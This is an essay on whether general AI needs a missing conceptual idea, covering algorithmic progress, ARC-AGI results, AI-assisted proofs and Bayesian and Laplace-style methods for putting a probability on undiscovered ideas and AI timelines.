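Researchers can measure the first condition by the compute-equivalent gain, a term used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. If f is always 2, the old method can match the new one with twice the compute, but if f grows as compute increases, the old method needs an ever larger multiple of the new method's compute to match it.

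The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, passes this test. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one token at a time and store information about what came before in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can access any earlier token directly and process all the tokens of a training text at once, which no adjustment of an LSTM's settings would make possible.

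Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that the gap would be about 352-fold at the amounts of computation used in 2023. The computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so LSTM developers would have been more than four years behind and falling further behind. But the experiments didn't find a limit to LSTMs' performance, so even this case doesn't prove the strict premise that the old method can't supply the ability at any size.

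Kaplan's 2020 results suggested spending most of any extra computation on larger models. With a hundred times the computation, a developer following that advice would use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow equally, by a factor of ten each. The benefit of this correction increases with scale, but it doesn't count as a new idea because it only adjusts two quantities that every developer was already choosing.

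Training by human feedback, which helped turn language models into chatbots in 2022, is harder to classify. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Adjusting the old training could not have produced this large gain. The method was a new idea, but it arguably didn't supply a missing ability, because the feedback mostly taught models to express knowledge they already had.

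Reasoning at answer time, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024, is a better candidate. The model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reward it when the final answer is right.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to show that pretraining loss doesn't capture the benefit of reasoning training. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared three OpenAI models with almost the same loss of about 0.90. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training,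 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137.

The first ARC-AGI benchmark showed the same pattern. Language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although they had become vastly larger. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7%. Letting a model write for longer is arguably only a setting, and people had been asking models to think step by step for years. But training a model to use the extra steps well is more than a setting, so reasoning at answer time counts as a new idea, though less clearly than the transformer does.

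These innovations arrived within about seven years, and all of them are compatible with next-token prediction, so it is unclear what "the present method" means. If it means pretraining alone, LeCun was probably right, but developers already use more than that. If it includes everything developers might add to a language model, there is much less evidence that it can't achieve general AI.

### Computation, method and small improvements

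Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same performance with less computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of research that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, puts about 200 models on a common scale using around 40 benchmarks. It estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If the computation used for training also grows about fourfold a year, better methods account for slightly more than half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

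Algorithmic progress may now account for a larger share of the gains at Anthropic. Kaplan writes that it has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. These Claude models are much stronger than GPT-4 but therefore used less than five times as much computation, whereas three years of growth at 4.1-fold a year would have meant almost seventy times as much. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if researchers need it to find out which methods work.

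This is strong evidence that progress doesn't come from size alone, but it could still come from many small improvements rather than one great idea. Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern between 2012 and 2023, a period in which an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way it encodes word order, and measured the effect. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the gains partly overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at that size.

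The experiments can account for a 3,360-fold gain at the computing budgets of 2023. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer alone makes up 72% of the total. These numbers are uncertain because the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the results for larger models are extrapolated. They also leave out reasoning training, which came later.

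Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017. As computation grew, the loss of both fell at nearly the same rate. Such improvements have the same effect as more computation, so no number of them amounts to a conceptual innovation. They would help us reach general AI sooner if scale would eventually be enough, but not otherwise.

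Other improvements become more valuable as models grow. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson gives the example of a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. In his made-up numbers, it might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who tried it only on small models could easily dismiss it. Some of the ideas that general AI needs may therefore already exist in papers that looked unimpressive when they came out.

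### What the ARC-AGI results show

Chollet's version of the argument is the easiest to test, because his benchmarks measure the ability he says is missing. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The benchmark's makers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and that scores under 5% are generally no better than noise. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

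ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive worlds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and memory among the new abilities the benchmark was meant to require. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that relies on long trial and error scores low. Leading models scored under 1% at launch. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November. With an adapted setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

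These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't learn unfamiliar tasks from a few attempts. They don't show whether a new idea was responsible, because OpenAI has published little about how Astra works. Some of the gain came from ordinary engineering, since at least part of what looked like a missing ability was a limitation of the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter that took GPT-6 Astra to 99.9% also preserves its reasoning.

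Progress on ARC-AGI-2 also didn't depend on the largest model. Competition entries have to run offline, so they can't use a company's best system. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and credits symbolic reasoning and methods that adapt a model while it works on a puzzle. This supports critics who said that method mattered more than size. It also shows how quickly people can find a suitable method once they have a clear target.

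Chollet could still argue that the machines are inefficient learners overall. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in the new environment but not the enormous amount of text it has already learned from, which his definition of intelligence does count. But general AI, as defined here, only has to perform as well as people. Its developers may spend as much as they like on training, provided they can get the data.

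Marcus has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he sees Astra as support for his view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he cites ARC Prize's finding that the model wrote down compact symbolic descriptions of the environments and worked with them, which he calls "extraordinarily" vindicating. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. He may be right that good reasoning needs symbols. But if Astra learned to use them in training, the present method may be able to supply this ability without a separately designed symbolic component.

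### Whether machines have new ideas in mathematics

Cao's doubt that language models can invent anything truly new can also be tested, and mathematics is a good place to do it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859.

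OpenAI also published a version of the local smoothing proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This establishes that the proof is correct, but not that it contains a new concept. A definition in a formal proof is only an abbreviation, so replacing the defined term with its full meaning would make the proof longer but leave it valid. Checking the logic therefore can't show whether a definition will transform a field or merely save space.

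Mathematicians usually judge concepts by what others can do with them. Around 1830 Évariste Galois used what are now called groups to determine which equations can be solved with a formula. The importance of groups became clear over the following century, as people applied them to geometry and physics. Proofs from October and November 2026 are too recent to judge this way.

It is easier to judge whether a machine came up with the main ideas of a proof. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and said they had verified, simplified and clarified them. They had little reason to understate their contribution. An idea that solves a problem after decades of failed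 attempts is new in any ordinary sense, so Cao's claim now looks too strong.

He could reply that the machine only recombined known techniques, but much excellent human mathematics does the same. Introducing a concept as important as the group would more clearly go beyond recombination, but very few mathematicians have ever done that, so human-level ability can't require it.

A machine that can have a new idea in mathematics may also be able to have one about how to build general AI. Transformer mentions speculation that AI does need a new paradigm and that people may not be the ones to find it. So even if general AI needs a new idea, systems built with present methods might supply it.

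### How new ideas let scaling continue

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests asking how different from current methods a new paradigm for general AI would need to be. He imagines a family tree of methods, with neural networks near the root, then deep learning, then transformers, then chatbots and reasoning models. Someone who thinks general AI needs a new paradigm should say where it would branch off. LeCun's would branch off after deep learning, so it would keep most of what developers now know about training large networks. Deutsch's would probably branch off much earlier. Alexander also uses the dates of past discoveries to estimate how long the next one might take.

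More importantly, he argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue when an older method stopped using extra resources efficiently. The transformer is one example, because its advantage over LSTMs grew with computation. Reasoning models are another. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. During that time, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast from around April 2024. Reasoning let developers also scale reinforcement learning and the time a model spends on each answer. Then pretraining began to improve quickly again.

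On this account, someone can believe both that general AI needs another idea and that progress will continue at roughly the present rate. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Companies are already looking for such ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures, and LeCun's and Silver's companies have each raised over $1 billion.

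Alexander expects that if scaling stalls, companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have and then resume progress. This is plausible if one of them works. But if Deutsch is right that hardly anyone in the field is looking for the necessary idea, there may be nothing suitable to try. Alexander's list also has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Researchers improved their methods during that time, but they were also waiting for faster computers and more data. If progress stalled again, it might be hard to tell whether the field lacked a new idea or the means to make an old one work.

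## Whether an undiscovered idea can be given a probability

Hassabis is judging existing methods when he says there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are missing. Forecasting general AI also requires a probability that somebody will find those ideas by a given date. According to an argument that goes back to Karl Popper, nobody can have rational grounds for that probability, because nobody can predict what people will discover.

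### Why future knowledge seems unpredictable

Popper set out the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against historicist theories, such as Marx's, which claim to have found laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, lays out its five steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods. So nobody can predict the future course of history, there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and the historicists' project fails. Thomas Malthus, for example, predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite, but he couldn't have known how much people would later learn about producing food.

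The argument depends mostly on its second step. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes Popper's reason for it: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone could state tomorrow's discovery today, along with the grounds for it, they would already have made it. Popper admitted that this wasn't a logical proof, but said he had a separate proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He also accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he applied his conclusion to history only as far as new knowledge influences it. That would include the arrival of general AI if it needs a new idea.

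The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold an example of Popper's in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents the wheel, so its invention can no longer be predicted. MacIntyre concluded that it is incoherent to predict a radically new concept, meaning one that people can't assemble from concepts they already have. He didn't count the flying machine as radically new, because anyone who knew about birds and machines could put the two together.

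Most inventions may not be radically new in this sense. In most theories of innovation, new technology comes mainly from recombining existing knowledge, according to *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016). *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024) applies this view to patents. It treats Edison's light bulb as the first combination of carbon filaments, inert gas and electricity. On this view, predicting an invention means predicting which components people will combine next. The paper also distinguishes surprises from inventions that people expected, as flying cars would be.

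Some candidates for the missing idea have already been proposed. LeCun, for example, has published his design, though it is uncertain whether it will lead to general AI. The wheel argument doesn't apply to that question because a forecaster can already describe the design, but it does apply to Deutsch's view that the field lacks a philosophical idea nobody has had yet.

Deutsch extends the argument to probabilities. In *Against Bayesianism*, he told the interviewer Joe Walker that nobody forecasting energy production in 1900 would have included nuclear power. Even someone magically told about it might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because they couldn't have known that an environmental movement would stigmatise it. Noah's Notes quotes Deutsch's general claim that when new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation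 can predict even "the probability of an outcome". He therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He accepts a probability that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, because it follows from a good explanation.

This goes further than Popper's reason supports. A forecaster can't know the content of a future discovery, but may still have grounds to expect one. Deutsch told Walker that human knowledge will affect the atmosphere more in the future than it does now, though he can't know what that knowledge will be. He would probably answer that he has an explanation for this, and that people who forecast general AI have only numbers. He also allows people to say what they personally expect, as long as they don't present it as a prediction. Davidson describes his probabilities as degrees of belief,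 so the two may disagree partly about whether a number can express an expectation.

One reason to think an undiscovered idea can be given a probability is that people have to make decisions that depend on whether it will be found. Someone who would pay $1 but not $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if general AI arrives by 2036 is treating the probability as roughly between 1% and 50%, even if they reject such probabilities in principle. And if nobody can say how likely the discovery is, there is no basis for calling it unlikely.

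### The hypothesis "something else"

A Bayesian starts with a list of hypotheses whose probabilities add up to 100%. When evidence arrives, the Bayesian multiplies each probability by how likely that hypothesis made the evidence, then rescales the results to total 100% again. A hypothesis that isn't on the list has, in effect, a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that this method has no rule for assigning a probability to a hypothesis that somebody invents later to fit the data.

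Walker raised with Deutsch a related objection from the economist Ken Binmore. Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, thought it made sense only in "small worlds", where people can consider every possibility before they act, which they can't do in research into general AI.

The usual remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", which gets the leftover probability. Suppose a researcher gives 50% to the hypothesis that scaling will be enough for general AI, 30% to the hypothesis that LeCun's world models will supply what is missing, and 20% to something else. An experiment then produces a result that had an 80% chance if scaling is enough and a 40% chance if world models are what is missing. To revise these beliefs, the researcher also needs to know how likely the result was under "something else", but that depends on what the something else is. If the result was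 10% likely under the catch-all, the probability of scaling rises to 74% and the catch-all falls to 4%. If it was 90% likely, scaling rises only to 57% and the catch-all grows to 26%.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, deal with this by giving the catch-all a set of probability assignments instead of one. When somebody proposes a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a new catch-all, and keep the ratios among the old hypotheses. This represents ignorance more accurately, but it weakens what can be proved about learning. Ordinary Bayesian learners whose list of hypotheses includes the true one are guaranteed to converge on it as evidence accumulates. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, and offers a modified method that keeps a version of it.

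In principle, a reasoner could do without the catch-all by starting with every hypothesis that a computer program can express. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives each hypothesis a prior of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability. Each hypothesis thus has a prior before anyone thinks of it. But no program can calculate these priors exactly, and a real forecaster still hasn't thought of most of the hypotheses.

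Physicists already use catch-alls. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) concerns supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner. Evidence supports supersymmetry less if something else could explain it, so for each piece of evidence the model includes the hypothesis that some viable theory outside supersymmetry and its main relatives explains it. Nobody has to describe this other theory, because the hypothesis specifies only what that theory would explain.

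The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a reason for assigning the catch-all a high probability in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that their successors came to accept. Newtonian physicists, for example, never considered that gravity might be the curvature of space and time. Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and saw no reason to think that today's scientists are different. If he is right, history gives people grounds to expect ideas that they can't yet describe, but not to predict when those ideas will come or whether any of them would lead to general AI.

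*The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) examines the reverse inference, that if scientists have looked hard for alternatives to a theory and found none, there may be few to find. But they may also have failed because the alternatives are hard to find. Similarly, decades of failing to find the missing idea for general AI may mean that no such idea exists, or only that it is hard to find.

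### When a new possibility comes into view

Ordinary evidence rules possibilities out, whereas a new idea adds one. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a theory of how beliefs should change in that case. If E and F are two events that a person could already conceive of, the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same:

P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F)

P₀ stands for the person's beliefs before the new possibility came into view, and P₁ for their beliefs afterwards.

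Suppose a researcher has no catch-all and gives 60% to scaling and 40% to world models. Somebody then proposes a third method, and the researcher gives it 25%. The rule divides the remaining 75% three to two, so scaling gets 45% and world models get 30%. A researcher who had set aside 20% for something else could instead give the new method part of that 20% and leave the other two hypotheses unchanged. Either way, the rule doesn't determine whether the new method deserves 25% or 1%. It also applies only after somebody has had the idea, so it can't give a forecaster a probability beforehand.

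Sometimes the old ratios should change too. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that becoming aware of a possibility can itself be informative. Someone who first heard of reasoning models in 2024, for instance, also learned that language models could make good use of extra computation when they answer. That was a reason to raise the probability of scaling relative to world models. In the paper's account, the person first enlarges the set of possibilities and then updates in the ordinary way on whatever else they learned. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the second step changes nothing.

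Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled people who, before a discovery, expect to learn of things they can't now imagine. They infer from people's choices how likely those people think this is. A company that keeps money in reserve for opportunities it can't yet describe seems to act on such a belief. The model also allows that the unimagined thing may not exist, as may be the case with the missing idea for general AI. So a person can consistently hold a probability for a discovery they can't describe, though whether that probability is reasonable depends on their evidence.

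### Forecasting a discovery without its content

The Stone Age forecaster could have avoided the difficulty by predicting that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. This prediction describes what the invention does and leaves its design to the inventor. People who forecast general AI likewise define it by the tasks it performs.

With the right kind of record, one can calculate the probability of meeting something unknown. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 beetles, and 40 of them are the only one of their species in the collection. The chance that the next beetle will belong to a new species is then about 40 in 1,000, or 4%, according to an estimate that Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. The reasoning is that if the naturalist took one beetle out of the collection at random, there would be a 4% chance that its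 species was missing from the rest. The naturalist can make this estimate without knowing what the new species will look like. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) develops a general theory of such beliefs for someone who samples objects one at a time and may meet a kind they have never seen.

A forecaster can treat mathematical conjectures similarly. If mathematicians have settled a fairly steady share of open conjectures each decade, the forecaster can estimate how many they will settle in the next decade without knowing any of the proofs. MacIntyre needn't object. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline of his book, lists statistical regularities among the things he considers predictable in human life.

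The record has to include failures, because a list of solved conjectures alone leaves out the problems that are still unsolved and makes discovery look faster than it is. Conditions also have to stay roughly the same. The record for conjectures comes almost entirely from human mathematicians, so it would have been a poor guide to the autumn of 2026, when AI settled several old problems within weeks. And the new case has to resemble the earlier ones. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* argues that the success of earlier scientific theories is weak support for a new one unless there is good reason to think it shares their prospects.

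General AI fits these conditions badly, because it is hard to say which earlier goals it resembles. People dreamed of flying for centuries and eventually managed it. Alchemists never turned lead into gold, though physicists have since done so in minute amounts with particle accelerators. Nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, because the laws of thermodynamics rule it out. Each comparison suggests a different probability for general AI, and history doesn't show which one is right. A forecaster can average over many comparisons, but the result depends heavily on which ones they include. This is one reason Davidson's estimate ranged from 1% to 18%.

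A forecast of general AI needs both the probability that researchers will find useful new methods and the probability that one of those methods will supply a particular missing ability. The first is easier to estimate. Within about seven years, AI researchers produced several useful methods, including the transformer, training by human feedback and reasoning at answer time, so it is reasonable to expect more in the next seven. There is much less evidence for estimating the second.

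### The probability of an unproved theorem

People who hope for a proof that general AI is impossible face a similar difficulty. If the claim is stated exactly enough to be a sentence in a formal system, the axioms imply it, imply its negation or leave it undecided. Under the laws of probability, anyone certain of the axioms must be equally certain of everything that follows from them. A perfect reasoner would therefore give the sentence 100% if it were a theorem and 0% if its negation were one, and in either case only someone who hadn't worked out all the consequences could give it 10%.

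Everyone is uncertain about some things that follow from what they already know. The digit of π in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰ follows from the definition of π, but nobody has calculated it, and 10% is a sensible probability that it is a 7. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty, and mathematicians face it all the time. Most of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis before the AI-assisted proof of November 2026, partly because computers had checked trillions of cases. Such evidence can mislead, though. The Mertens conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, held in every case checked, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

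MacIntyre thought that logic ruled out forecasts of this kind. He argued that, because of a theorem of Alonzo Church's, no program can identify any of the formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But the theorem only rules out a program that decides correctly, for every formula, whether it is provable. A program can still identify many provable formulas, and a forecaster only needs to be right more often than chance.

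The best-known theory of logical uncertainty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. Their 2017 paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compares each statement to a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50% on a given day means traders can buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day, while a separate process keeps proving theorems.

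The prices have to meet the logical induction criterion. Roughly, no trader who calculates trades with a reasonably fast program, and who can lose only a limited amount, may make unlimited profits over time. Suppose the market kept charging 50 cents for statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", for an endless series of digits. A trader could sell one share of each. About one in ten statements would turn out to be true, so the trader would gain 40 cents a share on average without predicting any digit. To prevent this, the price has to move towards 10 cents. The algorithm can thus learn a pattern long before anyone calculates the digits.

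A perfect reasoner would not pay 10 cents for a false statement, but the criterion protects the market only against traders with limited computing power. Meeting it therefore doesn't require knowing every consequence of the axioms.

The algorithm also gives probabilities to statements that nobody can prove or disprove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only on a proof, its prices would measure how likely a statement is to be proved rather than how likely it is to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares in every imaginary world that is consistent, by simple rules of logic, with what the proving process has established so far. The probabilities of a statement and its negation therefore add up to 100%, even if neither can be proved from the axioms.

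This work doesn't give a probability that general AI is impossible. The criterion concerns profits over an unlimited time, so the price of any single statement could be badly wrong for a very long time, and the algorithm is far too slow to use on such a question. But the work shows that someone can be uncertain about a possible theorem in a disciplined way, and that evidence short of a proof can change their mind.

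The probability that general AI is impossible also limits the probability that anyone will discover how to build it. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that it's impossible can't give more than a 70% chance to anyone ever building it, however quickly they expect new ideas to come.

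## How probabilities for general AI have been calculated

People who calculate a probability for general AI usually treat it as something researchers have repeatedly tried and failed to do, and ask how long such things tend to take. They can do this without knowing what the missing idea is, but they have to decide how hard the task looked before anyone tried it, and that decision largely determines their answer.

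### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success. It assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial.

To apply the rule to general AI, count each year of research as a trial and each year without general AI as a failure. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after many failures the small values of p become more likely than the large ones. The chance of success in the next year is the average of p, with each value weighted by how well it fits the failures:

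∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the same as if researchers had seen one success and one failure before they started.

Davidson made this calculation in 2021, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was

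65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of general AI by the end of 2036 was therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. (His own product has one extra factor, 81/82, which hardly changes the answer.)

The rule's starting point is a problem because it gives a probability of 1/2 before any attempt has failed. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the people at Dartmouth should then have expected a 50% chance of general AI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The forecast also depends on the length chosen for a trial, even when the research is the same. The chance within ten years falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

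A forecaster who starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that general AI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. But anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

### How Davidson changed the starting point

Davidson kept the trials but let the forecaster choose four inputs. He called the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses common sense and the history of technology but no information about what AI systems can do.

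The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of research. Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2, and Davidson's central choice is 1/300. Another input, the number of virtual successes, determines how quickly failures change the forecaster's mind. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is

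1/(N + n/v)

Suppose the yearly chance of success starts at 1/100 and a century of research fails. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/200. With ten it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson finds the last two results hard to justify. If the yearly chance were 1%, a century of failure would happen about 37% of the time, so it is somewhat surprising but not shocking. He mostly uses one virtual success. With this choice, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means about a 25% chance of success within a century and a 50% chance within 299 years.

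The forecaster also has to choose a starting date and decide what counts as a trial. The date matters less than one might expect. If serious research began in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, the chance by 2036 rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would cut the chance to 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age counted as much as a year in the age of computers. Davidson instead weights each year by its technological progress, which gives about 3%.

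With one virtual success and a start in 1956, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(300 + n), or 1/364 for 2021. The chance of failing every year from 2021 through 2036 is 363/379, so the chance of success by then is about 4%.

The same formula gives 1/370 for 2027, if nobody has built general AI by then, and 10/379, or about 2.6%, for the ten years to the end of 2036. So the forecast has fallen during the six years in which AI went from GPT-3 to proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Davidson deliberately excluded such evidence because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust for what they knew about AI. He acknowledged that some would consider the excluded evidence the most important of all. There now seems to be little reason to use his forecast without adjusting it.

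### Comparisons with other discoveries

Davidson chose a first-trial probability of 1/300 by looking at reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. He considers the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to develop. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. Taken literally, that median would suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/76. He allowed for the failed projects that the list leaves out and settled on a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to 1/300.

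He also looked for upper limits. If the same reasoning applied to every technology that scientists were working on in 2020, it might predict more revolutions than anyone expects. He supposed that ten potentially transformative technologies were under development and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive in a decade, which suggested a limit of about 1/100. Very few technologies have transformed work and society as general AI might. Assuming that two have, he got a limit of 1/130.

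One objection is that the method could also give a respectable probability to nonsense, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different, because people searched for the stone for centuries, no serious field is looking for it now, and experts don't think it is possible. This is a fair reply, but it means that the inputs already include a judgement about feasibility, so the calculation can't serve as independent evidence that general AI is feasible.

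He calls all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three gives a range from under 2% to about 9% by 2036. Another weakness of the method is that a slightly easier or harder definition of general AI would probably bring the same comparisons to mind and produce the same number.

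The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, recorded how long notable conjectures stayed open. According to Davidson, mathematicians had about a 1 in 170 chance of settling an open conjecture in any given year. If that rate stayed constant, half of all conjectures would still be open after about 118 years. Using 1/170 as the first-trial probability for general AI gives about a 6% chance of achieving it by 2036. Davidson considers this comparison the least informative, because proving a conjecture is so unlike building a machine.

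AI has since helped to settle two conjectures within weeks of each other, in the autumn of 2026. The local smoothing conjecture had been open for 35 years and the Riemann hypothesis for 167. Two solutions so close together are unusual, because the old rate would produce about one every 20 months on a list of 100 open conjectures. The conjectures' ages are consistent with the old rate, at which 37% would still be open after 167 years. To calculate a new rate, someone would also have to count the conjectures that AI systems tried and failed to settle.

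### Counting researchers and computation

If machines can speed up mathematics this much, they can presumably speed up AI research too, which would make a calendar year a poor unit of effort. Davidson partly addressed this in 2021 with a version of his model that counts each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as one trial. He used percentages because his uncertainty about the effort needed spanned several orders of magnitude, and because each further year of work usually adds proportionally less to what a field knows.

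He took 4.3% a year as the normal growth of a research field and 11% as the growth of AI, so on a logarithmic scale a year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159, and the next 16 become about 40. The chance of general AI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or about 8%.

These growth rates are for research done by people. Suppose that AI systems did enough research in 2027 to double the total effort since 1956. That year would count as about 16 ordinary years, and the chance of success in it would be about 3.4% instead of 0.5%. The framework can therefore account for automated research if someone can say how much human work the AI systems are replacing.

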